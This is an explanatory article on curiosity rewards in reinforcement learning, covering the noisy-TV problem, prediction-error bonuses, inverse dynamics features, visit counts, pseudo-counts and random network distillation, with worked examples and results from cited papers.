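# Curiosity objectives in reinforcement learning and the noisy-TV problem

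## Why agents are given a reward for exploring

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. A curiosity objective is an extra reward that the agent computes for itself when it meets something new, surprising or informative. Researchers add it because many tasks give rewards so rarely that an agent acting at random may never receive one, which leaves it nothing to learn from. However, in a well-known failure, an agent rewarded for encountering unpredictable things can get stuck watching something that nobody could ever predict, such as static on a television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and much of the work on artificial curiosity since 1991 has gone into avoiding it.

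### A maze with nine rooms

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in room 1, and the exit is in room 9, the furthest away. At every time step the agent can move forward, turn its gaze 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step.

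The maze is enough to introduce the vocabulary of the field. The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, here mainly where the agent stands and which way it faces. The agent does not get the state. It gets an *observation*, the picture in front of it, and two rooms can look alike. Its *actions* are the four moves. Its *policy* is its rule of behaviour: for each observation, a probability for each action. The *return* is the total reward of a run, with later rewards counting for less:

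$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an exit that the agent reaches after 100 steps is worth 0.37, and one that it reaches after 500 steps is worth less than 0.01, so a policy that reaches the exit sooner earns a higher return. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the full formal version, a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds one probability rule for how each action changes the state and another for what the agent then observes.

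An untrained agent picks among the four actions with equal probability. Left and right turns mostly cancel, so it needs 72 actions on average to turn 90 degrees from its initial heading. It then has to line up with a doorway, cross into the next room and repeat the process several times. If the shortest route took 60 actions, the chance of choosing that exact sequence would be about one in $10^{36}$. Many other routes also lead to the exit, so the real odds are better, but still very poor.

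Training for longer does not help much, because of the way these agents learn. Burda and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that runs the policy, compares the actual returns with predicted returns, and makes the actions that turned out better than predicted more likely. Until the agent reaches the exit, every return is zero, so walking towards room 9 and spinning on the spot in room 1 score the same, and PPO has no basis for favouring either. The agent that learned from the exit reward alone never found the exit in any trial. When Burda and colleagues added a curiosity reward, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. This is one maze and a handful of runs, so it does not measure how much curiosity helps in general, but it does show that a curiosity reward can give an agent something to learn from when the exit reward alone provides no signal.

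Researchers call a reward like the one in the maze *sparse*. The best-known case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, an October 2018 post, it was the only game in which DQN, the agent that made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari, managed 0% of the average human score. Savinov and Lillicrap's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the everyday example of someone looking for a particular cheese in a supermarket as big as a maze, with no sign along the way of whether they are getting closer.

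A designer could add hints by hand, such as a small reward for each doorway the agent goes through. But the designer must already know the route, and the hints are easy to get wrong. An agent rewarded for each doorway may walk back and forth through the same one. The designer also has to write new hints for every task.

### A reward the agent pays itself

The alternative is to let the agent supply the missing signal. The general form, in the notation of Hou and colleagues, is

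$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

The *extrinsic reward* $r_t^{e}$ comes from the task, such as the +1 at the exit or points in a game. The agent computes the *intrinsic reward* $r_t^{i}$ itself, and many papers call it an exploration bonus. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic reward. In a side experiment on five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues gave the extrinsic reward a weight of 1 and the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.01, without any tuning, and the bonus improved the score in four of the games. They left the best way of combining the two rewards for later work.

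The learning algorithm itself needs no change, since it maximises whatever sum of rewards it receives. Almost every step now brings some reward for exploring, which fades in places the agent has already been. In the maze, room 1 is rewarding until it becomes familiar. After that the doorway to room 2 gives a larger reward, and then whatever lies beyond room 2, so the most rewarding place keeps moving outwards until the agent stumbles on the exit. From then on, the agent can also learn from the extrinsic reward. However, the fading means that the reward changes while the agent learns, which makes training less stable.

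Some researchers drop the task and set $r_t^{e}=0$ at every step. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) observes that babies and scientists explore even when nobody rewards them, and treats this purely self-motivated case as the main one. It is also the cleanest test of a curiosity formula because, without extrinsic reward, $\beta$ only rescales the total and the agent's behavior follows entirely from the definition of $r_t^{i}$.

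According to Schmidhuber, the designer specifies the goal of understanding the world as a recipe for computing rewards, and the learning algorithm works out which behaviour earns them. The designer therefore need not know in advance how to explore a maze. But the algorithm will find the behaviour that the recipe rewards, even if the designer intended something else.

### The unopened door and the fair coin

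The most direct way to reward exploration uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The agent's exploration reward is the *prediction error*, the distance between the predicted observation and the actual one. Models predict poorly in situations where they have had little training data, so large errors should mark places worth exploring, but predictions can also fail for other reasons.

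Suppose the maze contains a door that the agent has never opened, so the world model cannot predict what is behind it. The agent opens the door and finds a corridor. The model trains on what the agent saw, and after a few more visits it predicts the corridor correctly. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, and that more experience can remove, is called *epistemic uncertainty*, from the Greek word for knowledge.

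Suppose there is also a fair coin on the floor that the agent can toss. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. This error comes from *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is randomness in the environment itself that no amount of experience reduces.

Prediction error often mixes what an agent has yet to learn with noise it can never predict. An agent that does not know whether a coin is fair can learn something from tossing it. After 10,000 tosses, the standard error of its estimate is down to half a percentage point and it has little left to learn about the coin, but the next toss is as hard to predict as ever. Hou and colleagues write the mixture as $o' = g(s',a)+\epsilon$, where the next observation $o'$ is a part $g$ that follows from the new state and the action, plus noise $\epsilon$ that has nothing to do with how the environment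 works. Ideally, the agent would be rewarded for what it does not yet know about $g$. But it observes only $o'$, so it cannot tell from a single large error whether the cause is an unfamiliar corridor or a coin toss.

According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a prediction can also fail because the model lacks the information or capacity to represent what happens, or because the training procedure doesn't find a good model that does exist. Either problem can produce errors that persist even in a world with no randomness. For example, a deterministic program can fill a screen with static, which is as unpredictable as a coin flip to a network that cannot work out the program. Whether something counts as noise therefore depends partly on the model that has to predict it, so aleatoric uncertainty is harder to identify in practice than in the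 coin example.

### The noisy television

Suppose the maze also contains a television, and the agent has the remote control. In Savinov and Lillicrap's version, the television has a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and every press of the button switches to a random one. Even if the agent has seen every show many times, it cannot predict which one comes next, so every press produces a prediction error, which earns a reward. Eventually the agent stays in front of the television permanently instead of looking for the exit.

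Suppose a new corridor and the television both give an intrinsic reward of $c$ at first. The corridor's reward shrinks by a tenth with each step as the world model learns, while the television's stays constant. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a run that never ends, the discounted total is about $9c$ for the corridor and $100c$ for the television. The television can also outweigh the exit. If the exit is 100 steps away and gives a single reward of 1, its discounted value is 0.37 (leaving aside what the agent collects on the way), so a television that gives more than 0.0037 per step after weighting by $\beta$ is worth more. Lowering $\beta$ would reduce the television's reward, but it would reduce the reward for exploring new rooms by the same factor.

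The agent is correctly maximising the sum that its designers wrote down. A tossed coin or leaves moving in the wind could replace the television as the source of noise, and OpenAI's post compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

The thought experiment has two versions. In one, the screen shows static whatever the agent does. In the other, the agent can call up the noise at will, for example with a remote control, and this is called *action-triggered noise*. A world model that ignored everything outside the agent's control would be safe from the always-on screen but not from the remote control, because the agent's own button press causes the change. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes this weakness in its history of the problem.

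The effect of a noisy TV also depends on what it shows. An agent rewarded only for pictures it had never seen would run out of new ones fairly soon on a TV that repeats the same channels, but it might never run out of new static. A fix that works on one kind of TV can therefore fail on another, so "robust to noisy TVs" means little unless the reader knows which kind the experimenters used.

### Where the idea and the name come from

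Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the prediction-error reward in 1990 at the Technical University of Munich and followed it with a conference paper, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). In a retrospective in *Deep Learning* (2019), he describes the design as a contest between two networks. A world model learns to reduce its prediction errors, while a controller, which chooses the actions, earns reward when those errors are large. The controller therefore has to keep finding situations the model has not mastered, and it moves on once the model can predict them.

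In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) soon pointed out a flaw in rewarding the controller for the world model's errors. In a non-deterministic environment, the controller will concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep collecting reward even though the model has no prospect of improving. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead.

The television image is absent from that paper and appears later, in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), where Schmidhuber describes an agent in front of a screen full of white noise. He compares it with an agent that always stays in the dark, whose experience is perfectly predictable and just as uninteresting. Rewarding predictability instead of surprise would therefore not solve the problem, because an agent could earn that reward by staying in the dark.

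The name "noisy-TV problem" is harder to trace. Later papers, including Hou and colleagues', tend to credit Burda and his co-authors in 2018. But the *Large-Scale Study* introduces the problem as "a common thought experiment", which suggests that the phrase was already in use. Burda and colleagues ran the experiment by putting a television in their maze. Another name, the "couch-potato" issue, appears in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020), which takes it from Savinov and his co-authors.

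### A faulty formula or a deeper problem

Schmidhuber described the flaw and proposed a repair in the same 1991 paper. Thirty-four years later, Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration in the presence of noisy televisions an open problem. Perhaps the engineering has just been slow. On that view, prediction error was a poor proxy for what an agent has left to learn, and an accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty that takes little compute would solve the problem.

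Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, imagines a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds white noise. An agent that learns to open only the red boxes avoids the noisy-TV problem. But if room 1 of the maze held an endless supply of red boxes, the same agent might never see room 9. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wanted the agent to find, and the only term in the equation that can express this is the extrinsic reward, which stays at zero until the agent reaches the exit. So capture by noise may be a fault of particular formulas, which better formulas will fix, or it may be the most visible sign that nobody can fully write curiosity down as an objective.

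## Rewarding prediction error

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its world model's prediction errors. This is still the simplest kind of curiosity reward, and many later versions change only what the model has to predict.

### The loop

A typical version repeats five steps:

1. An encoder, which is a network $\phi$, turns the current observation $x_t$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x_t)$, its *features*.
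2. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the world model predicts the features of the next observation. Call this prediction $\hat\phi_{t+1}$.
3. The agent takes the action and receives the next observation $x_{t+1}$, which the encoder turns into $\phi(x_{t+1})$.
4. The agent's intrinsic reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:
$$r_t^{i}=\left\|\hat\phi_{t+1}-\phi(x_{t+1})\right\|^2$$
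5. The world model trains on what happened, so that it makes a smaller error the next time.

Meanwhile, the reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make the same error larger. In practice, the networks train after each round of many steps. The *Large-Scale Study* typically ran 128 copies of an environment in parallel and took 128 steps in each between updates, or 16,384 steps per round.

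The encoder can also leave the image unchanged, so that the model predicts raw pixels. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026), Schmidhuber's original reward worked on raw observations and used the unsquared distance.

Burda and colleagues start from a more general definition, the *surprisal* of the outcome:

$$r_t^{i}=-\log p\big(\phi(x_{t+1})\mid x_t,a_t\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. An outcome that the model considered certain earns 0, and one that it gave a chance of one in a thousand earns about 6.9. For continuous features, $p$ is a probability density. Suppose the model's distribution is a Gaussian (a bell curve) in each of $d$ features, centred on the prediction $\hat\phi_{t+1}$, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ every time. Then

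$$-\log p=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left\|\hat\phi_{t+1}-\phi(x_{t+1})\right\|^2+\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

Since $\sigma$ is constant, the last term adds the same amount at every step, and the fraction at the front only changes the scale. Dropping both leaves the squared error, which is therefore the surprisal of a model that assigns the same uncertainty to every prediction, whether of a blank wall or a screen of static.

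### A screen of 200 random pixels

Suppose the television has 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and redraws them all at every step. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Over 200 pixels, the error totals 50 at every step, and further training cannot reduce it. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that never looks away collects a discounted total reward of $50/(1-0.99)=5{,}000$.

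Suppose a new room gives a reward of 100 on the first visit and half the previous reward on each later visit. The total is $100+50+25+\dots$, which never exceeds 200 even without discounting, so the screen is worth at least 25 such rooms. The screen is worth more than even a maze with infinitely many rooms if the agent needs more than two steps to reach each new room and sees nothing surprising on the way, because the agent then averages less than 50 per step in the maze.

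Early in training, this agent may look like a good explorer. A room next door gives a reward of 100 and the screen gives only 50, so the agent visits the room first. Once the nearby rooms are familiar, the screen gives the higher reward.

Using surprisal instead of squared error does not solve this problem. Even the best model that outputs a probability for each pixel has a surprisal of $200\ln 2\approx 139$ per step. Burda and colleagues point out that, in general, the expected reward under a perfect model equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The agent will therefore look for the most random events it can reach.

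Bhaskara and Wang ran almost exactly this example as an experiment. Their world is a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, and each cell in the right half shows 200 new random pixels on every visit. The agent starts just on the noisy side of the boundary and moves one cell at a time, and its only reward is the prediction error. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the world model could predict the left half and averaged the results over five runs.

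When the agent moved at random, the model's mean error was 2.35. With the prediction-error reward, it was 7.11, and the agent stopped visiting the left half within the first few thousand steps. These errors are unsquared distances, so the error of 50 in the example above corresponds to $\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel in the left half would also score 7.07. The curious agent's model was therefore no better than a constant guess on the half of the world that it could have learned perfectly.

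The comparison favors the random agent, as Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge. Their grid has no walls, so an agent moving at random will cross into the learnable half quite often, whereas random movement never found the exit in the nine-room maze. But the noise captured the curious agent completely, even without a remote control.

### Features that leave out the leaves

Predicting pixels makes the agent vulnerable to any visible randomness, even if it is irrelevant to the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, and the agent gains nothing from knowing it. The paper divides the causes of change in the agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver),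 and things that it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as the leaves. A good set of features would cover the first two categories and leave out the third.

Their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* learns its features from a guessing task. A network called the *inverse dynamics model*, $g$, receives the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them:

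$$\hat a_t=g\big(\phi(x_t),\phi(x_{t+1})\big)$$

The encoder and $g$ train together to make these guesses more accurate. If the walls in the picture shift to the left, the agent probably turned right, so features that record the position of the walls improve the guess. Features that record the leaves do not, because the leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does. A second network, the forward model $f$, predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the reward:

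$$\hat\phi_{t+1}=f\big(\phi(x_t),a_t\big),\qquad r_t^{i}=\frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi_{t+1}-\phi(x_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the scale. In the experiments, the encoder reduced four small greyscale frames, 7,056 numbers in all, to 288 features.

The guessing task also rules out a trivial solution. If training only made the features easy to predict, the encoder could output zeros for every picture. The forward model would then make no errors, and the agent would get no curiosity reward anywhere. But zeros contain no information about the action, so the inverse model would fail.

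Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a research environment built on the game Doom, using a map of nine rooms with a single reward for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, both the module and a version that predicted pixels learned the task, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity failed. From 350 steps away, the pixel version never succeeded, and the module reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since they ran each algorithm three times. They also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest. The benefit therefore came from what the prediction errors measured, not from random variation in the reward.

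They then covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise and repeated the 270-step task. The module still reached a perfect score, while the pixel version, which had solved the task without noise, did much worse. This is good evidence that the features ignore irrelevant noise, but only a mild test of the noisy-TV problem. The noise filled the same part of the view at every step, so it added about the same reward wherever the agent stood. It could hide the differences between familiar and unfamiliar rooms, but it gave the agent no reason to stay in one particular spot.

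### The remote control

The module's features do not protect the agent from noise that the agent can cause itself. Suppose the agent can press a button that switches the television to a random channel. To infer that the agent pressed it, the inverse model must detect that the channel changed. The encoder processes each observation separately, so the simplest way to make the change detectable is to give different channels different features. The same training that removed the leaves from the features therefore keeps the television programme in them. The forward model receives the button press as input but cannot predict which channel comes next, so every press earns a reward.

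Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, a small control task whose state is a car's position and velocity. They divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many an agent visited during training, averaging over five runs. With inverse-dynamics curiosity, the agent visited 91 bins. They then added an extra control. Whenever the agent set it above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers in place of its true position and velocity. Coverage fell to 13 bins, a loss of 86%. Some loss is unavoidable because the car explores nothing while frozen, but the six other exploration methods in the comparison lost between 12% and 64% of their coverage under the same conditions.

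Even without noise, the guessing task can produce features that leave out things that affect the agent. A car with another driver can run the agent over, but its movements may not help the model guess which action the agent just took. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include such things. The task can also be too hard to teach the encoder much. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* reports that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an inverse model trained on 400,000 observations guessed the action correctly only about 15% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

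### Fifty-four environments

Pathak and colleagues had used two games. Burda and colleagues then ran the first large-scale study of agents that learn from curiosity alone. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, a version of *Pong* in which curious agents control both paddles, and the nine-room maze with and without a television. The agents learned only from prediction error, except in the mazes, where they also earned a reward for reaching the exit. The researchers used the game scores to evaluate the agents afterwards.

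They also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm, so it treated death as a transition back to the start of the game. Squared errors are never negative, so if the rewards stopped when the agent died, the agent would have a reason to stay alive that had nothing to do with curiosity. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score.

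Burda and colleagues compared four ways of encoding the observations. The first uses the pixels themselves. *Random features* come from a network whose weights stay at their random starting values. *Inverse dynamics features* are the ones from Pathak and colleagues' module. A *variational autoencoder* learns to compress each picture into a short code from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. The researchers wanted features that are stable (the encoder does not change during training), compact (few numbers, without irrelevant detail) and sufficient (nothing important is missing), and no option clearly met all three criteria:

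| | Pixels | Random features | Inverse dynamics | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compact | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |

Stability matters because changes in the encoder also change what the world model has to predict, which creates prediction errors that have nothing to do with the environment. On eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, pixels did badly throughout, and the autoencoder was somewhat unstable and did no better than random features or inverse dynamics features. Burda and colleagues therefore ran only those last two on the full set of Atari games.

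The agent with inverse dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the 48 games, and the agent with random features did so in 70%. The paper also reports that they were ahead of the randomly acting agent for most of training in 71% and 67% of the games, respectively. Inverse dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, so learning the features brought little advantage on Atari. Learning them may matter more when the environment changes. When agents trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* moved to a level with different colours, only the inverse dynamics features carried over.

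In at least a quarter of the games, the curious agents scored no better than random play, and in some, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they scored worse. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with exploring, or that the agent may explore badly. Although the curious agents were never rewarded for scoring, in some games they came close to agents that had learned from the score. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

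Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because game designers place new things along the path to the goal. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player has to get further through the level to see something new, and getting further is also the aim of the game. In *Breakout*, the player scores by hitting bricks, and every brick that disappears leaves a less familiar pattern. If they are right, the results reflect the design of games as much as they reflect curiosity, and an agent might do far worse in an environment that wasn't designed for players.

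This is plausible, but the study did not test it, for instance by comparing ordinary games with versions that placed the novelty away from the points. Burda and colleagues also describe a simpler mechanism that could explain part of the result. Dying sends the agent back to the opening scene, which the model already predicts well, so the agent gets more reward by staying alive, and in many games a longer life means more points. Level design also cannot fully explain the result, because the agents learned a kind of walking with a simulated four-legged robot and learned to hit balls in a juggling task, and neither environment has levels.

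OpenAI's post on the same experiments reports behaviour that shows how loosely curiosity and the score can be connected. In *Pong*, the agent tried to prolong the rally instead of winning. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the emulator broke and started cycling through random background colours. In *Bowling*, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. The researchers think this is because the scoreboard flashes in a hard-to-predict way after a strike. The flashing scoreboard works much like a noisy television, except that the agent has to bowl well to see it. If the scoreboard flashed after every miss instead, the same reward would presumably teach the agent to miss.

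### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues saw no agent captured by noise in the ordinary games, so they built an environment to show that it could happen. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. They trained agents on the exit reward and the curiosity reward combined, some with inverse dynamics features and others with random features.

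The television drastically slowed learning with either kind of feature, but some runs eventually learned to reach the exit consistently. Burda and colleagues do not explain these recoveries. One possibility is that PPO's policies always keep some randomness, so even an agent that mostly changes channels will occasionally wander off, and a few chance arrivals at the exit may be enough for the extrinsic reward to take effect. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, no extrinsic reward could draw the agent away from the noise. The maze result is therefore weaker than the thought experiment, in which the agent never leaves the television. But the delay is a problem in itself, and a designer would not know in advance which runs will recover.

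The noisy-TV problem appeared in an ordinary game later in 2018, when Burda and colleagues tested forward prediction on *Montezuma's Revenge*. They reported the test in their paper on random network distillation, a bonus that replaces predicting the next observation with a different prediction task. They used *sticky actions*, which means that the controller sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This practice is recommended on Atari because the games are deterministic and an agent could otherwise memorise a sequence of moves.

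According to OpenAI's post, the researchers had expected curiosity to work well in such a largely deterministic game. Instead, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, a sticky action decided whether the agent's next step took it across, so the model could not predict which room would appear. A small amount of noise in the controls therefore made a large difference to the picture. The agent's final mean score was 400, while PPO with no exploration bonus reached 2,497. The comparison is rough because the two agents seem to have used different types of policy network, but there is no sign that the bonus helped. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

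The randomness in these games came from a standard precaution in the test procedure, not from an added television. A robot with slightly unreliable motors would face the same kind of noise all the time.

### Four sources of prediction error

The same paper names four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks information or is too simple (*model misspecification*), and training that fails to find a good model (*learning dynamics*). Only the first makes prediction error a useful guide to exploration. A deterministic world has no randomness, but missing information, an overly simple model, and failed training can still cause lasting errors there. Each can make a deterministic screen act like a noisy TV, as small changes to the 200-pixel example show.

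Prediction error can stay high because the model lacks information. Suppose the screen runs through a long, fixed list of patterns, in which each pixel is white half the time, and a counter inside the TV determines which pattern comes next. Anyone who could read the counter would predict every pixel. A model that sees only the current picture, and can't tell from it where it is in the list, does best by predicting 0.5 for every pixel. Its squared error is 50 at every step, the same as for true static.

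The model may also have all the information it needs but be too simple to use it. Suppose each pixel turns white when exactly one of two visible switches is on, and all four settings of the switches are equally common. A linear model, which can only add up weighted inputs, does best by predicting 0.5 in every case. Its error over 200 such pixels is again 50. A network with one more layer could learn the rule exactly, and the screen would then give no reward.

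Finally, a large enough network may still fail to learn the rule because its training settles on a poor solution. Bhaskara and Wang point out that, while the agent explores elsewhere, a model can also get worse at predicting transitions it had already learned. In the extreme case, an agent could alternate between two ordinary rooms forever if training on each one erased what the model had learned about the other.

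Researchers disagree about whether missing information should count as noise. OpenAI's post groups it with randomness as a cause of the noisy-TV problem. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* treats missing information as a good reason to explore and only randomness as irrelevant. Its example is a labyrinth of similar-looking rooms, where the agent can find out what is in the next room by entering it, and a world model with memory can use what it saw for the rest of the run. Both positions make sense, but for different cases, because the agent may never get to see some missing information, such as the counter inside the television.

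A better world model would handle some of these cases. More memory helps with missing information, and a larger network can represent more complicated rules. But as long as the agent's reward depends on predicting what happens next, no improvement to the model removes the error from a coin toss or a sticky action. Burda and colleagues therefore changed what the network predicts to something that is never random.

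## Rewarding rarely visited states

A curiosity reward can be based on *novelty* instead of on predicting what happens next. The agent keeps a record of where it has been and earns more reward the less often it has visited a state or similar ones. Even a completely random outcome can stop being rewarding once the agent has seen it often enough. Random network distillation, the bonus that Burda and colleagues tested against forward prediction on *Montezuma's Revenge*, works this way. The simplest version, and the easiest to understand, is counting visits.

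### Counting visits

In a small world, the agent can keep a table of every state $x$ and action $a$ and count how often it has taken that action in that state. Strehl and Littman published the standard bonus of this kind in 2008. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, write it as part of a rule for the value of each state:

$$V(x)=\max_{a}\left[\hat R(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big]+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right]$$

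Here $V(x)$ is the discounted total of rewards and bonuses the agent expects from state $x$ onwards, and $\hat R(x,a)$ is the average reward action $a$ has brought in state $x$ so far. The expectation runs over the next states $x'$, weighted by how often each has followed. The last term is the bonus, where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $x$. With $\beta=1$, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. Because $V(x')$ includes later bonuses, the agent also gains from moving towards states where it has rarely tried the available actions.

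The bonus uses a square root because the typical error of an average over $n$ random outcomes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bonus therefore shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about the average, even when individual outcomes stay random.

Adding the bonus makes the agent optimistic. If $\beta$ is large enough, the agent treats each action as about as good as it could still be, given the data. When it tries the action, either the optimism was right and it earns a high return, or the count goes up and the optimism shrinks. Strehl and Littman used this to prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy stays below a limit that depends on the size of the world. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking as fast as $1/N$ can give such a guarantee. After 100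 tries, $1/N$ is 0.01, while $1/\sqrt{N}$ is still 0.1, so an agent with the faster-shrinking bonus can give up on a good action after an unlucky start.

### Pictures that never repeat

The table is useless when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. The count for the current picture is almost always zero, whether the agent is in a familiar corridor or a new room. The agent needs a count that carries over between similar pictures.

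Bellemare and colleagues get one from a *density model*, which assigns a probability to any picture based on the pictures so far, ignoring their order. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the current picture, and $\rho'$ its probability after the model has trained on that picture once more. If the model were simply counting, there would be a count $\hat N$ and a total $\hat n$ such that

$$\rho=\frac{\hat N}{\hat n},\qquad \rho'=\frac{\hat N+1}{\hat n+1}$$

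Solving the two equations gives the *pseudo-count*:

$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the model assigns two pictures the same probability, 0.02. If training on the first picture once raises its probability to 0.03, its pseudo-count is about 2. If training on the second once raises its probability only to 0.0201, its pseudo-count is about 196. A picture that hardly changes the model must resemble many that the model has already trained on, even if the agent has never seen that exact picture.

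Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew steadily with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which by the end had reached about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the far side. The ratio between the two positions' pseudo-counts also differed from the true ratio. Pseudo-counts are therefore better for judging which of two states is more familiar than for estimating how many times the agent has visited either one.

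The density model also has to learn more slowly as data accumulate. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which extends the method to a neural network, stresses this condition. If the model always moved its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest picture, the formula would give $\hat N=99\rho$, so the count could never exceed 99, however often the picture appeared.

Hashing is a simpler way to group similar pictures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, describes a method that converts each state into a short code and counts the codes in a table. A 16-bit code, for example, has 65,536 possible values, and all pictures with the same code share one count. The code is hard to choose. If it is too coarse, a new room may share a count with an old one, and if it is too fine, similar pictures get different codes and their counts stay near zero. *Episodic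 Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports that hashing did poorly in earlier comparisons in visually rich three-dimensional environments.

### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a copying task. For each new observation $x$, the method works as follows:

1. A *target network* $f$ turns $x$ into a list of numbers. Its weights are random and never change.
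2. A second network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, receives the same observation and tries to output the same numbers.
3. The squared distance between the two outputs is the intrinsic reward:
$$r^{i}=\left\|\hat f(x)-f(x)\right\|^2$$
4. The predictor trains on the observations that the agent has collected, which reduces its error on them and on similar ones.

The target's numbers are meaningless and only give the predictor something to learn that differs from picture to picture. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so a large error in copying the target suggests that the picture is unfamiliar.

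Burda and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether prediction error tracks novelty. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as a novelty bonus should. The method depends on the predictor generalising imperfectly. A perfect learner could work out the whole target network from a few pictures and match its output everywhere, so the bonus would vanish even in rooms the agent had never entered. Ordinary training did not generalise that well in the digit test.

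Burda and colleagues argue that RND removes two of the four sources of prediction error, randomness and an inadequate model. The target network always produces the same output for the same picture, so the correct answer doesn't depend on chance. The predictor receives the same input as the target, and the designer can give both networks the same architecture, so it is always possible for the predictor to copy the target exactly.

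The forward-prediction agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* got stuck moving between two rooms because its model could not predict which would appear next. The RND predictor instead learns to match the target network's output for whichever image does appear. Once it can do that for both rooms, moving between them yields almost no curiosity reward.

### The 2018 results on Atari

Two practical details helped the method work. The target network cannot adapt to the brightness or contrast of a game, so Burda and colleagues rescaled the observations first. They also estimated the intrinsic and extrinsic returns separately, and let the intrinsic return continue past the end of a game. In their example, a player attempts a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room, and would be too cautious if a failed jump cut off all her future curiosity rewards. The extrinsic return still stopped at the end of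 each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die and repeat this forever.

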